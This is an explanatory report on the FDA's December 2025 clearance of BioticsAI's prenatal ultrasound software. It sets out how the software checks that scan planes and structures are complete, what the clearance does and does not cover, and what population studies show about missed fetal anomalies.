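# BioticsAI's FDA clearance for AI prenatal ultrasound software

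## The clearance in brief and the background to it

BioticsAI is a US startup that makes software for prenatal ultrasound. On 22 December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared the software for sale. The FDA's letter and summary (2025) describe a program that recognises the standard views of a mid-pregnancy scan, identifies normal body parts in them and helps clinicians check that the scan is complete. In January 2026, Iraola Iribarren's Euronews article *AI-powered ultrasounds get medical approval. Here’s how they may revolutionise prenatal screenings* described a tool that detects malformations, a function that does not appear in the FDA's documents. Whether such software helps clinicians find more abnormalities depends largely on which description is meant.

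### The anatomy scan

The anatomy scan is a detailed ultrasound examination of the fetus, usually done at 18 to 22 weeks of pregnancy. In its guideline, the International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG, 2022) recommends offering the scan to every pregnant woman, even if her early scan was normal, and allows it until about 24 weeks. Clinicians check the heartbeat, count the fetuses, estimate age and size, and look at the placenta and amniotic fluid. Most of the work is examining the fetus's body from skull to feet, for which ISUOG's minimum checklist has more than two dozen required items.

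In the United States, a sonographer, a health worker trained in ultrasound, usually does the scanning. An obstetrician, a radiologist or a specialist in maternal-fetal medicine, the branch of obstetrics that handles high-risk pregnancies, then interprets the images. That physician may not do any of the scanning and may read the images after the woman has gone home. Elsewhere, one clinician often does both jobs. ISUOG does not limit the scan to a particular profession, but it asks for training, regular practice, quality checks and an established way of referring suspicious cases.

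An ultrasound image shows a thin, flat slice through the body, and a small tilt of the probe produces a different slice. A plane (or view) is a slice that guidelines have standardised and clinicians recognise by its landmarks. To measure the width of the fetal head, for example, the sonographer looks for a slice at the level of the thalami, two masses deep in the brain, with the two hemispheres symmetrical and the cerebellum not visible. If the cerebellum is visible, the slice is at the wrong angle for that measurement, but it may be close to the transcerebellar plane, which clinicians need for examining the back of the brain. A structure is a body part that should be visible in a given plane, such as the cerebellum in the transcerebellar plane.

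The four-chamber view of the heart lets a sonographer check several features in a single slice across the fetal chest. A normal heart has two atria, which receive blood, and two ventricles, which pump it out, with an unbroken wall between the ventricles. It should lie in the left of the chest, with its axis pointing roughly 45 degrees to the left, and take up no more than about a third of the chest's area. ISUOG recommends magnifying the image until the heart fills at least a third to a half of the screen. Sonographers who follow the University of Washington's *OB Basic and Detailed Anatomy Protocol 4.23* (2024) record the four-chamber heart and the stomach side by side on a split screen, since both organs normally sit on the fetus's left.

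Even a perfect four-chamber view does not show the great arteries leaving the heart, so a fetus whose aorta and pulmonary artery are swapped can have four normal-looking chambers. ISUOG therefore adds views of the two outflow tracts, where blood leaves the ventricles, and a view of the large vessels above the heart. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–ACOG–AIUM–SMFM–SRU Practice Parameter for the Performance of Standard Diagnostic Obstetrical Ultrasound*, which five US medical societies revised together, lists similar views but includes the vessel views only where they are technically feasible.

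The sonographer works through a set list because each plane shows only some malformations, and a physician who reads the images later can see only what was recorded. The US societies therefore ask for images of all appropriate areas, normal as well as abnormal. These can be hard to get because the fetus may be in the wrong position or keep moving, and a high maternal body mass index makes some structures difficult to see. When an examination remains incomplete, ISUOG advises repeating it or referring the woman to another examiner, because abnormalities are eventually found in 0.5 to 5 per cent of such cases. *Liability in ob/gyn ultrasound*, an article in the trade magazine Contemporary OB/GYN, warns physicians that an incomplete study raises both the chance of missing a significant abnormality and the risk of legal liability.

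A complete set of images does not guarantee that every malformation will be detected. ISUOG warns that even the best operators with the best equipment miss some malformations, and that others become visible only later in pregnancy.

### Three tasks for software

Software can do three different things with an image from an anatomy scan: recognise the plane, confirm that a structure is visible, or flag an abnormal finding.

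Recognising the plane means labelling the image, for instance as a four-chamber view. Once software has labelled every image, it can list the planes still missing. In Cure's *Spotlight On* (2024), an interview for a health-startup competition, BioticsAI co-founder Robhy Bustami described the kind of mistake he had in mind. An obstetrician had sent a patient for a scan and received about half of the expected images, with a report of an abnormality in the fetal brain. She saw at once that the image said to show the brain showed the abdomen.

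To confirm structures in a four-chamber view of the heart, for example, the software checks whether it can find the left ventricle, the right ventricle, the wall between them and so on, and marks each as found or missing. A structure may be marked missing because the image is blurred, the angle is slightly off, the software made a mistake, or the fetus really lacks it, so a clinician has to look and decide.

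Flagging an abnormal finding means judging that something in the image looks wrong, such as a left ventricle that is far too small or a gap in the wall between the heart's ventricles. Software can perform the other two tasks well without being able to do this. If it only confirms structures, it may correctly mark that wall as found even when there is a hole in it. A few entries in ISUOG's checklist require only that a structure be present, but most of those for the head require it to be "normal in appearance". Software that finds the cerebellum therefore completes only part of that entry, and the clinician still has to judge whether the cerebellum looks normal.

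Software that only recognises planes and confirms structures could plausibly still help clinicians find more abnormalities, by prompting them to get a better image or take a second look. For example, if a ventricle is truly absent, a "missing" mark may lead a careful clinician to the malformation. This is a hypothesis about how clinicians behave, which tests of the software alone cannot settle.

The French company Sonio makes this distinction between two of its products. Sonio Suspect helps clinicians identify malformations from as early as 11 weeks, while Sonio Detect is a quality assurance algorithm, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Sonio's latest ultrasound AI module*. When the FDA cleared the second version of Detect, AuntMinnie reported that it recognises planes and finds structures in the brain, heart and chest, among other things. BioticsAI's cleared software does the same kind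 of work as Detect.

### How a device reaches the US market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Many devices in the middle class, class II, reach the market through a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The applicant chooses a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and argues that its own device is substantially equivalent. To qualify, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or a different technology that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and is as safe and effective. If the FDA agrees that the devices are substantially equivalent, it clears the new one.

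BioticsAI took this route, with Sonio Detect as its predicate. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on 31 March 2025 and found the software "substantially equivalent" on 22 December. Sonio had announced in August 2023 that its software was the first of its kind to receive FDA clearance (Quartz, 2023), so BioticsAI could compare its software with a product that regulators already knew.

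The comparison establishes only that a new device is as safe and effective as an older one for the same purpose. If that purpose is to recognise planes and structures, the FDA can clear the device without proof that clinicians who use it find more malformations.

That purpose is fixed in the indications for use, the official statement of what a cleared device is for. The FDA found BioticsAI equivalent only for the indications attached to its letter, and it reminded the company that labelling must be truthful and not misleading. A major change in function, such as adding abnormality flags, would ordinarily need a new submission. Makers of AI devices can ask the FDA to agree to certain updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, but the database entry for BioticsAI shows no such plan.

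Premarket approval is the more demanding route, and the FDA generally requires it for class III devices, which carry the highest risks. The applicant cannot rely on a predicate and must show with its own evidence, normally including clinical studies, that there is reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. The FDA calls only devices that pass this process "approved", so the "medical approval" in the Euronews headline is a common misnomer.

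If a low- or moderate-risk device is too new to have a predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own regulation, and later applicants can use the device as their predicate. A recent example in obstetric ultrasound is Delivery Date AI, software from Ultrasound AI that predicts when a woman will give birth. RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN250007*, a page in a database of FDA decisions, shows that the FDA received the request on 17 March 2025, two weeks before BioticsAI's application, and granted it on 11 February 2026. The agency created a class II category for "delivery date prediction" software. Hall (2026) reports in *FDA Issues De Novo Clearance of Ultrasound AI Software* that the developers trained the software on millions of ultrasound images. BioticsAI did not need a new category because Sonio Detect was already in a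 suitable one.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Nearly all the evidence on such software uses two measures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the feature being looked for that the test reports as having it, and specificity is the share of cases without the feature that the test reports as not having it.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stored images, of which 200 are four-chamber views. Software labels 180 of those 200 correctly, so its sensitivity is 90 per cent. Of the other 800 images, it correctly excludes 760 and wrongly labels 40 as four-chamber views, so its specificity is 95 per cent. In total it labels 220 images as four-chamber views, and 180 of those labels, or about 82 per cent, are correct.

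If the software had the same two rates when flagging heart defects in 1,000 fetuses, 20 of whom had one, it would catch 18 and miss 2. It would also raise a false alarm for 49 of the 980 healthy fetuses, so only about one alarm in four would be real. This is because heart defects are much rarer than four-chamber views. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate among healthy fetuses produces many false alarms, each of which can mean another appointment and a frightened family.

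AuntMinnie reported that Sonio Detect's second version found brain structures with 93.4 per cent sensitivity and 94.9 per cent specificity. These rates measure how well the software finds parts of the brain in an image, so they can't be used to work out how many malformed brains it would help a clinician notice.

### The company

Bustami and Salman Khan launched BioticsAI in San Francisco in 2021, according to *AI-powered ultrasound* (2023), a page by Startmate, one of the company's investors. Bustami had worked as an AI engineer at IBM Watson and comes from a family of obstetricians; Khan had sold software to health systems. In September 2023 the company won $100,000 in the Startup Battlefield, a pitching contest at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco. Yatta's *Our highlights from TechCrunch Disrupt 2023* (2023) reports that the organisers picked 200 startups from more than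 3,200 applicants and let 20 of them pitch to the judges.

The founders' early plans went well beyond what the FDA later cleared. In the February 2024 Cure interview, Bustami described software that would check more than 90 planes and structures, locate malformations and alert the obstetrician to them, and write the report. A May 2026 job advertisement, BioticsAI's *Clinical Application Specialist (Prenatal Ultrasound)* (2026), still lists "detection support" among the aims of the company's technology and mentions the FDA clearance in the next sentence, so a reader could easily think the clearance covers detection support too.

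Bustami based his case for the product on the claims that a third of patients in the United States receive incomplete scans and that half of the patients whose fetus has a malformation are misdiagnosed. He named no study for either claim.

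## Population studies: how many abnormalities routine scans miss

Published research roughly matches Bustami's claim that half of cases are misdiagnosed. *Accuracy of a first- and second-trimester ultrasound scan for identifying fetal anomalies*, a 2024 review by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical studies, estimates that a single mid-pregnancy scan finds 50.5 per cent of structural anomalies (malformations of organs or body parts). Iraola Iribarren took the detection rates in her Euronews article from the same review: 38 per cent for one early scan, 51 for one mid-pregnancy scan and 84 for both. She rounded them correctly but did not mention how uncertain they are.

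### The Cochrane estimates

The reviewers looked for studies of pregnant women who were at low risk or had not been selected by risk, and who had an early scan at 11 to 14 weeks, an anatomy scan at 18 to 24 weeks, or both. The search covered 1997 to July 2022 and found 87 studies with 7,057,859 fetuses, of whom 25,202 had a structural anomaly. The reviewers compared the scan results with what doctors found at birth or in a post-mortem examination.

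| Scans | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of the sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scan only | 37.5% (31.1–44.3) | Low | 99.9% |
| Anatomy scan only | 50.5% (38.5–62.4) | Very low | 99.8% |
| Both scans | 83.8% (74.7–90.1) | Low | 99.9% |

The certainty ratings are the reviewers' judgement of how far to trust each estimate, and "very low" means the true rate could be quite different. The reviewers had concerns about the methods of all 87 studies. Their main concern was the reference standard, because in some studies the checks on babies after birth were weak or covered only some of the babies.

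Cochrane estimates that an anatomy scan alone would produce about 205 false diagnoses among 98,224 healthy fetuses. Software that flags abnormalities with the 95 per cent specificity of the earlier heart-defect example would raise about 4,900 false alarms in the same group. Clinicians would have to recognise nearly all of these as false to keep the rate of false diagnoses where it is now.

### Why two scans look so much better than one

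A second scan gives clinicians another chance to find an anomaly, but that explains only part of the gap between 51 and 84 per cent. If 100 fetuses have an anomaly, the early scan detects about 38. An anatomy scan that detected half of the other 62 would bring the total to 69. To reach 84, it would have to detect 46 of the 62, or almost three-quarters.

Differences between the studies probably account for much of the rest. Women generally joined the single-scan studies after the first trimester, when other examinations might already have found the malformations that were easiest to detect, leaving the anatomy scan to find the subtler ones. Many of the two-scan studies took place in single specialist hospitals and did not always exclude women referred from other clinics. No study compared the two approaches directly. The 33-point gap is therefore a poor guide to what a health service would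 gain by adding an early scan.

English data show that earlier detection can strongly distort the anatomy scan's apparent performance. *Detection rates of a national fetal anomaly screening programme* (2023), an audit of 12,694 diagnoses in pregnancies due between April 2017 and March 2020, puts the detection rate for exomphalos at only 59.4 per cent. That is low for a conspicuous condition, in which some of the abdominal organs lie in a sac outside the body. But Karim, Broughan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of first-trimester ultrasound on early detection of major fetal anomalies*, found that by 16 weeks English hospitals had already spotted 87 to 89 per cent of the cases diagnosed before birth. The 59.4 per cent is the anatomy scan's detection rate for the few that remained.

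### Organs, hospitals and countries

The average detection rate was 50.5 per cent, but rates varied greatly between organs. In the single-scan studies, clinicians found 90.8 per cent of abdominal wall anomalies but only 33.3 per cent of those in the digestive tract, according to Cochrane. Even with both scans, they found only 46.5 per cent of digestive tract anomalies.

The English programme screens for a set list of serious conditions, and its anatomy scans find most of them:

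| Condition | Found at the anatomy scan (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Both kidneys absent | 98.7% (95.4–99.6) |
| Spina bifida (incompletely closed spine) | 93.8% (91.8–95.3) |
| Hypoplastic left heart (underdeveloped left side) | 92.7% (90.0–94.8) |
| Cleft lip | 89.5% (87.8–90.9) |
| Transposition (the two great arteries swapped) | 84.9% (81.7–87.5) |
| Tetralogy of Fallot (a hole between the ventricles with a narrowed outflow to the lungs) | 75.4% (72.1–78.4) |
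| Atrioventricular septal defect (a hole in the centre of the heart) | 69.2% (65.8–72.4) |
| Diaphragmatic hernia (abdominal organs in the chest) | 60.8% (56.5–65.0) |

These rates are mostly far above 50.5 per cent because the list leaves out many smaller or less visible anomalies. England's National Congenital Anomaly and Rare Disease Registration Service (NCARDRS) reported that clinicians detected 68.0 per cent of all recorded anomalies before birth in 2019. A claim that scans miss half of abnormalities is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which abnormalities were counted.

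Results also depend on where a woman has her scan. Karim and colleagues surveyed 110 English hospital trusts about their early scans and linked the answers to national records of 14 major anomalies, covering just over a million pregnancies. Trusts with no set protocol for checking anatomy at the early scan found 27.7 per cent of the prenatally diagnosed cases before 16 weeks, while trusts with the most detailed protocols, which included the heart, spine or face, found 40.4 per cent. The difference fits the idea that sonographers find more when they have a list of things to check, but the protocols may not be the only cause, because the researchers could not adjust for the sonographers' skill or the patients' risks.

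Specialist hospitals tend to detect more abnormalities than national screening programmes. *Why are congenital heart defects being missed?* (van Nisselrooij, Teunissen and colleagues, 2020) gives detection rates for heart defects of 30 to 60 per cent in screening programmes in most developed countries, against 80 to 90 per cent in single-centre studies. The national early scan that the Netherlands introduced in 2021 detected 31.6 per cent of anomalies of all types, according to *Undetected cases after implementation of first‐trimester anomaly scan in low‐risk population* (Bronsgeest, Lust and colleagues, 2025). Cochrane's estimate for early scans, which drew heavily on specialist centres, was somewhat higher, at 37.5 per cent.

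Detection rates are harder to compare directly between countries. EUROCAT, the European network of registries for congenital anomalies (those present at birth), attributes the variation in these rates to the tests available, their accuracy and the operator's experience. To protect privacy, it publishes the rates as a spread across registries and restricts the display of small numbers. Its country tables show terminations after a prenatal diagnosis, which range from none in Malta to 8.35 per 1,000 births in five French regions. However, that figure depends on laws and parents' choices as well as on detection.

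### How common anomalies are

Iraola Iribarren's Euronews article gives the prevalence of major congenital anomalies as 23.9 per 10,000 births, which is ten times too low. Iraola Iribarren attributes the figure to the latest European Commission data, but the European registries' figure is 23.9 per 1,000 births, for 2003 to 2007.

Newer records confirm the correction. EUROCAT says congenital anomalies affect around 25 in 1,000 pregnancies. Its *Indicators 2018-2022* reports 6.07 terminations after a prenatal diagnosis per 1,000 births. That alone is about 61 per 10,000, so the total cannot be 23.9 per 10,000. In England, NCARDRS counted 213.3 affected babies per 10,000 births in 2018, or about one in 47.

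Rates differ between registries partly because some find cases more thoroughly than others. EUROCAT Northern Netherlands' *Prevalence of congenital anomalies* gives 344.7 per 10,000 births for 2015 and 305.0 for 2023. EUROCAT Northern Netherlands attributes the recent decline in its case numbers largely to incomplete registration, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that babies were healthier.

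At a rate of 23.9 per 1,000, 2,390 of every 100,000 pregnancies would involve a major anomaly. If one anatomy scan detected 51 per cent of these anomalies, clinicians would miss about 1,171, and if two scans detected 84 per cent, they would miss about 382. Given the confidence interval for the single scan's detection rate, the number it missed could range from about 900 to 1,470.

The numbers in this example are not fully comparable, because EUROCAT's count includes genetic conditions such as Down syndrome, which may cause no visible malformation, while Cochrane's detection rates are for structural anomalies. The calculation also gives a missed minor kidney anomaly the same weight as a missed fatal heart defect, and counts a malformation as missed even if a later scan finds it. The two totals differ by 789 fetuses, but an early scan would not necessarily prevent that many missed diagnoses,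 because the studies recruited so differently.

The Cochrane review gives a more cautious example, with 1,776 structural anomalies per 100,000 fetuses. One anatomy scan finds 896 of them and misses 880. The review gives 1,448 as the number found with both scans, which looks like a misprint for 1,488, because only the higher number matches the 83.8 per cent sensitivity and the review's stated difference of 592 between the approaches.

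### Why clinicians miss abnormalities

Detection rates do not show why scans miss malformations. To find out, someone has to re-examine the stored images of fetuses whose malformations came to light later. Van Nisselrooij and colleagues did this for babies born in the north-west of the Netherlands in 2015 and 2016 with a heart defect that needed surgery or a catheter procedure within a year, and no other malformation. Sonographers had missed the defect at the anatomy scan in 58 of 114 babies, even though all Dutch sonographers must pass a national examination and undergo a quality check every two years.

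The researchers obtained images for 45 of the missed cases and 47 of the detected ones. Two heart specialists gave each of four standard heart planes a score from 0 to 5, with one point for each feature that the image showed properly, such as both atria or the wall between the ventricles. They counted a total of at least 12 out of 20 as adequate. They then looked for the defect itself and sorted the misses by cause:

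| Cause | Missed heart defects |
|---|---|
| Missing or poor planes, with the defect not clearly visible | 22 of 45 (49%) |
| Defect visible in the images but not recognised | 14 of 45 (31%) |
| Defect not visible in adequate images | 9 of 45 (20%) |

This sorting does not separate planes the sonographer never captured from planes captured poorly. In a separate count, at least one of the four planes was absent from 47 per cent of the missed cases, against 22 per cent of the detected ones. Part of that difference may arise because a sonographer who already suspects a heart defect has a reason to take more and better pictures.

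Ordinary scans are sometimes incomplete. In a random sample of 120 normal Dutch scans, 26 per cent lacked at least one heart plane. This is not far from Bustami's claim that a third of US patients receive incomplete scans, although the Dutch figure covers only the heart.

The sonographers who missed defects scanned healthy fetuses about as well as randomly chosen colleagues did, so they were not generally careless. Heart images were inadequate in only 14 per cent of their scans of healthy fetuses, compared with 64 per cent of the scans in which they missed a defect, though the two groups were scored on different systems. An abnormal heart may be harder to line up in the standard planes, and a sonographer who cannot get the usual image may accept a poor one, even though the difficulty is a warning sign.

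The 31 per cent figure for visible but unrecognised defects may be too high. The two specialists did not know the diagnosis or whether the sonographer had caught it, but they knew that every fetus in the study had a heart defect, which makes subtle signs easier to spot.

Maternal body mass index (BMI) may contribute to the poor images, but two studies did not establish a link between BMI and missed defects. In the Dutch heart study, 54 per cent of the women with a missed defect had a BMI above 25, against 34 per cent of those with a detected one. The difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06), but the study was too small to rule out an effect. Bronsgeest and colleagues found no association between BMI and missed major anomalies at the early scan, but their study included only 23 misses. *Four-section approach of fetal congenital heart disease at 11–13+6 weeks* still lists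 BMI among the influences on missed heart defects, alongside the examiner's experience, the resolution of the equipment and the age of the fetus.

At the early scan, timing affects detection far more than image quality does. Of 127,979 Dutch pregnancies with a normal early scan, 1,164 had a structural anomaly that was diagnosed later, before 24 weeks. Bronsgeest and colleagues could classify 1,157 of these and judged that 87 per cent had been undetectable at the early scan, either because the anomaly was not yet visible or because the protocol did not cover that part of the body. Another 11 per cent were often detectable, and the remaining 2 per cent, 23 major anomalies, should always have been detectable. At least one required plane was missing from the scans of 52 per cent of those 23 fetuses, compared with 21 per cent of 19 healthy fetuses.

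### What a completeness check could catch

A completeness check such as BioticsAI's is most clearly useful when a sonographer forgets a plane or saves the wrong one. It can also prompt another attempt when an image is too poor to show a structure. It cannot change the fetus's position or make the mother's tissue easier to scan through, and it cannot help find a malformation that has not yet appeared.

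The Dutch heart study allows a rough estimate of the most that such prompts could achieve. If they led sonographers to replace every inadequate set of images, and sonographers then saw and recognised the defect in every new set, detection would rise from 49 to about 74 per cent. In the study, however, sonographers caught the defect in only 36 of the 50 fetuses whose stored images clearly showed it. If they recognised defects in the new images at the same rate, detection would reach about 67 per cent. Even this estimate is generous, because some fetuses never give a good view and clinicians may ignore prompts. It also assumes that the software checks all four heart planes.

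The benefit would depend heavily on the defect. Stored images were available for 13 missed holes between the ventricles. None of the holes was visible, and the images were inadequate in 10 cases, so better images might have helped. For coarctation, a narrowing of the aorta, the signs were visible in 7 of the 9 missed cases with images, but the sonographer did not recognise them. These signs are often differences in proportion, such as one ventricle being smaller than the other. Confirming that both ventricles are present would not reveal this, so catching such cases requires software that flags abnormal findings.

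Software may be more helpful when a body part is missing. Six of the 23 major anomalies missed at the Dutch early scan were arms or hands that had not formed fully, although the protocol requires the sonographer to check for both. A program that required images of two complete arms might have prompted a second look. It would not have helped with the five missed cases of hydrops, a build-up of fluid in the fetus, because all the required planes were present and looked normal.

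### Misses that never reach the records

Incomplete follow-up tends to make screening look better than it is. A malformation found on a scan is recorded in the woman's file, but a missed one is counted only if a doctor diagnoses it later and the diagnosis reaches the researchers or the register. Suppose 100 fetuses have an anomaly and clinicians find 60 before birth. If 10 of the 40 missed cases never reach the register, the detection rate appears to be 60 out of 90, or 67 per cent, instead of 60 per cent.

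Longer follow-up can reveal more missed abnormalities. In *Factors affecting the accuracy of fetal cardiac ultrasound screening*, the early scan missed 19 heart defects, 12 of which were found only after birth. All 12 were minor, but a study that stopped at the anatomy scan would have counted only 7 misses. The Dutch study of early scans counted only missed anomalies diagnosed before 24 weeks, and Karim and colleagues left out anomalies found after birth because they were studying the timing of prenatal diagnoses. The two studies' figures of 27.7 and 40.4 per cent would be lower as shares of all affected babies. *Fetal structural anomalies diagnosed during the first, second and third trimesters*, a Brazilian study, excluded many cases because the women dropped out of follow-up or had no results from after the birth.

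Gaps in the records can also create false trends. NCARDRS reported that English clinicians detected 73.5 per cent of anomalies before birth in 2018 and 68.0 per cent in 2019. But it knew the timing of the diagnosis for only 86.5 per cent of the 2018 cases, compared with 95.0 per cent of the 2019 ones, so the apparent fall may reflect better records rather than worse scans. Similarly, Perraud, Garne and Morris (2025) point out in *EUROCAT Monitoring of Congenital Anomalies* that a rise in prevalence may mean only that doctors are using new diagnostic methods to find more of the existing cases.

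Registers of affected babies also omit healthy fetuses that were falsely diagnosed. If a hospital's detection rate rose after it started using AI, the register could not show how many more families had been wrongly alarmed.

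## The FDA record: what the software does and what it was cleared for

A completeness check can help only with the planes and structures it covers. The most detailed public description of what BioticsAI's software covers is the 510(k) summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. Applicants write these summaries, so the statement that testing showed "safe and effective use" is BioticsAI's. In the letter, the FDA found only substantial equivalence.

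### One scan, step by step

A sonographer freezes the ultrasound picture and saves it as a still image. The clinic sends the image over its network to BioticsAI's cloud service in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The software also accepts single frames from a recorded clip. Clinics can send images during or after the scan, and clinicians see the results in a web browser.

Three AI components then process the images. The first, AI-1, labels each image as head, face, chest, abdomen or limbs, and can give an image more than one label. For most regions, the label depends on which planes the image shows. For example, AI-1 labels an image "head" if it shows any of three standard brain planes. It labels an image "limbs" if it shows any of ten items, such as a thigh bone, a hand or an ankle.

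AI-2 looks for 13 planes: four of the abdomen, three of the head, three of the face, and one each of the heart, the thigh bone and the spine. For each plane, it selects the image with the highest confidence score. For example, if three images in a scan show the back of the brain and score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.62 for the transcerebellar plane, AI-2 presents the one that scored 0.97 as the transcerebellar image.

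If the sonographer had forgotten that plane, one of the 60 images would still have the highest score, perhaps 0.08. The software therefore needs a minimum score, below which it reports the plane as not detected. BioticsAI mentions "operating points", the usual term for such cut-offs, but gives no values. Raising the cut-off would make the software accept fewer wrong images but reject more good ones.

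The highest-scoring image may not be the most useful. A high score probably means that an image closely resembles the typical pictures the software learned the plane from, and an image that clearly shows a malformation may look less typical. The clinician can still open the other images in the software's image viewer.

AI-3 identifies structures using a neural network that marks the areas of an image it classifies as particular body parts. The software turns these areas into a list, then filters out combinations that make no sense, such as a cerebellum in a picture of a leg. BioticsAI lists 47 structures that AI-3 can find. With the 13 planes, that makes 60 items, compared with the more than 90 that Bustami described to Cure in February 2024.

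The software compares the structures it has found with those that the plane should contain according to ISUOG's guidelines and those of the American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine (AIUM). It highlights planes and structures in one of three colours:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The software detected the plane or structure |
| Red | The software can recognise this plane or structure but did not detect it |
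| Yellow | The software does not yet support this item, so a clinician has to check it |

Clinicians can override these results during or after the examination. They can assign an image to another plane or change a structure from "not found" to "found", or the reverse. When they click "Confirm Screening Results", the software fills in a report template with the planes and structures. A wrong green mark that nobody notices will go into the report too. The clinic can then export the report to its image archive.

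### What a red mark means

Suppose a sonographer saves a sharp, correctly angled image of the back of a healthy fetus's brain. AI-1 labels it "head" and AI-2 picks it as the transcerebellar plane. AI-3 finds the cerebellum, the cerebral peduncles (two bundles of nerve fibres in the midbrain) and the cisterna magna (a fluid-filled space behind the cerebellum). All three structures appear in green.

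The software marks the cerebellum in red when it doesn't find it in a scan, but the mark looks the same whatever the reason. The sonographer may have tilted the probe slightly, or the skull may have cast a shadow over that part of the brain, in which case a new image should solve the problem. The software may have missed a cerebellum that is plainly visible, in which case the clinician only needs to change the entry to "found". Or the fetus may have no cerebellum, or one too underdeveloped for the software to recognise, in which case the woman needs to see a specialist.

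A missing cerebellum is very rare, so nearly every red mark for the cerebellum will come from a poor image or a software error. In BioticsAI's bench test, the software missed about 12 per cent of the brain structures present across images of all qualities. Clinicians will therefore see red marks in many scans of healthy fetuses. After correcting dozens of them, a clinician may be quick to dismiss a mark for a structure that is actually missing.

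If the cerebellum is absent, the red mark may also appear in a different place. The cerebellum is the main landmark of the transcerebellar plane, so without it AI-2 may not recognise the plane and may report the whole plane as missing. The sonographer would then try again and fail again. As in the Dutch study of missed heart defects, the repeated difficulty is a warning sign that only the sonographer can recognise.

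The software may correctly mark a cerebellum in green even if it is too small, because BioticsAI describes the software as checking whether a structure is present, not measuring its size or judging its shape.

### Gaps in the coverage

The software covers the heart less completely than the number of structures suggests. AI-2 identifies only one heart plane, the four-chamber view. AI-1 recognises images from five heart planes, including both outflow tracts, but gives them all the same label. It can therefore apply that label after seeing only a four-chamber view, even if the sonographer forgot to image the other four planes.

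BioticsAI's cleared software checks only one heart plane directly. AI-3 partly makes up for the lack of direct checks on the others by looking for the aorta, the pulmonary artery and the two outflow tracts in any heart image, so a scan without the outflow views could still produce red marks beside those structures. The estimate that prompts for better images might raise detection of serious heart defects to about 67 per cent assumed that software checks every heart plane.

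Even with a full set of heart images, checking only whether structures are present would miss some serious defects. In transposition, the aorta and the pulmonary artery are both present but leave the heart from the wrong ventricles. The software could correctly mark both as found, and a clinician, or software with a different function, would have to identify the defect.

The limbs have the weakest coverage. AI-2 identifies only one limb plane, that of the thigh bone, which is also the only limb structure on AI-3's list. AI-1 accepts any one of its ten items as evidence of a limb, so a fetus with a missing forearm could pass this check with an image of its thigh. A program that required images of two complete arms might have helped with the arm and hand defects that Dutch sonographers missed, but BioticsAI describes no such requirement.

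Clinics can still use their own, longer protocols. The yellow marks show which items the software cannot assess, and at least remind the clinician to look at them. How useful the marks are will depend on how many a clinic sees in each scan.

### The indications for use and their limits

Under its indications for use, the software analyses fetal ultrasound images to "automatically detect views", find anatomical structures in them and "facilitate quality criteria verification". "Views" are planes, and the quality criteria are the checks for expected structures. The software is a "concurrent reading aid" for healthcare professionals "during and after" image acquisition and interpretation. The indications do not mention malformations, abnormal findings or diagnosis.

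A concurrent reading aid shows its output while clinicians are still forming their own opinion, whereas some other medical software shows its results only after the clinician has recorded a first judgement. Concurrent use makes sense for a completeness check, since a sonographer needs to know about a missing plane while there is still time to capture it. But a row of green marks may also influence clinicians before they have looked closely at the images.

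The FDA cleared the software for prescription use only. BioticsAI names sonographers, obstetricians, maternal-fetal medicine specialists and fetal surgeons as the intended users.

The summary also sets limits that follow from the company's testing:

- The software is for use only with ultrasound machines made by GE.
- Patients must be between 18 and 44 years old.
- The pregnancy must have reached at least 18 weeks, and the company tested images up to 39 weeks.

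The clearance covers only GE machines, which is narrower than the founders planned. Bustami had told Cure that the software could plug into any ultrasound machine. The clearance also starts at 18 weeks, which excludes the scan at 11 to 14 weeks. The 84 per cent detection rate that Iraola Iribarren quoted for two scans therefore includes a scan for which the software is not cleared.

### Nine months of review

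The FDA reviewed BioticsAI's application, K250959, for 266 days, from 31 March to 22 December 2025. It reviewed Sonio's applications faster, taking 165 days for the first version of Sonio Detect (10 February to 25 July 2023) and clearing the second in 77 days (9 February to 26 April 2024).

The 266-day review includes any time BioticsAI spent answering the FDA's questions, and the FDA does not publish that correspondence, so the review's length alone does not show that the agency had serious doubts. The clearance letter refers to a filing received on 26 November 2025, so BioticsAI was still supplying material less than four weeks before the decision. The letter for Sonio Detect's second version refers only to the original filing date. Sonio was also updating a product the FDA already knew, while BioticsAI was presenting a new one.

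BioticsAI submitted a traditional 510(k), the standard form of the application. Without a predetermined change control plan, the company must decide, with the help of FDA guidance, whether each update to its AI models needs a new 510(k). Quality rules require it to review, approve and document even smaller changes.

### The predicates behind the clearance

BioticsAI's predicate is the second version of Sonio Detect, which had predicates of its own. The line leads back to an ordinary ultrasound machine:

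| Device | Cleared | Predicate | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Voluson SWIFT (K201828) | 11 October 2020 | GE Voluson P series, an ultrasound machine (K180535) | SonoLyst, a feature that analyses a frozen image |
| Sonio Detect, first version (K230365) | 25 July 2023 | SonoLyst in the Voluson SWIFT | Cloud software for several makes of machine |
| Sonio Detect, second version (K240406) | 26 April 2024 | Sonio Detect, first version | Location of the placenta, sex of the fetus, Philips machines |
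| BioticsAI (K250959) | 22 December 2025 | Sonio Detect, second version | A different connection to the clinic's network |

Innolitics, the consultancy that handled BioticsAI's application, hosts a copy of the FDA's documents on the Voluson SWIFT. GE presented the SWIFT as a general-purpose ultrasound machine and compared it with one the company already sold. The last difference listed between the two is SonoLyst, which analysed an image when the sonographer froze it and selected the matching items in the machine's Scan Assistant list. The machine's indications for use did not mention SonoLyst's function, and GE stated that the clearance had not required clinical studies.

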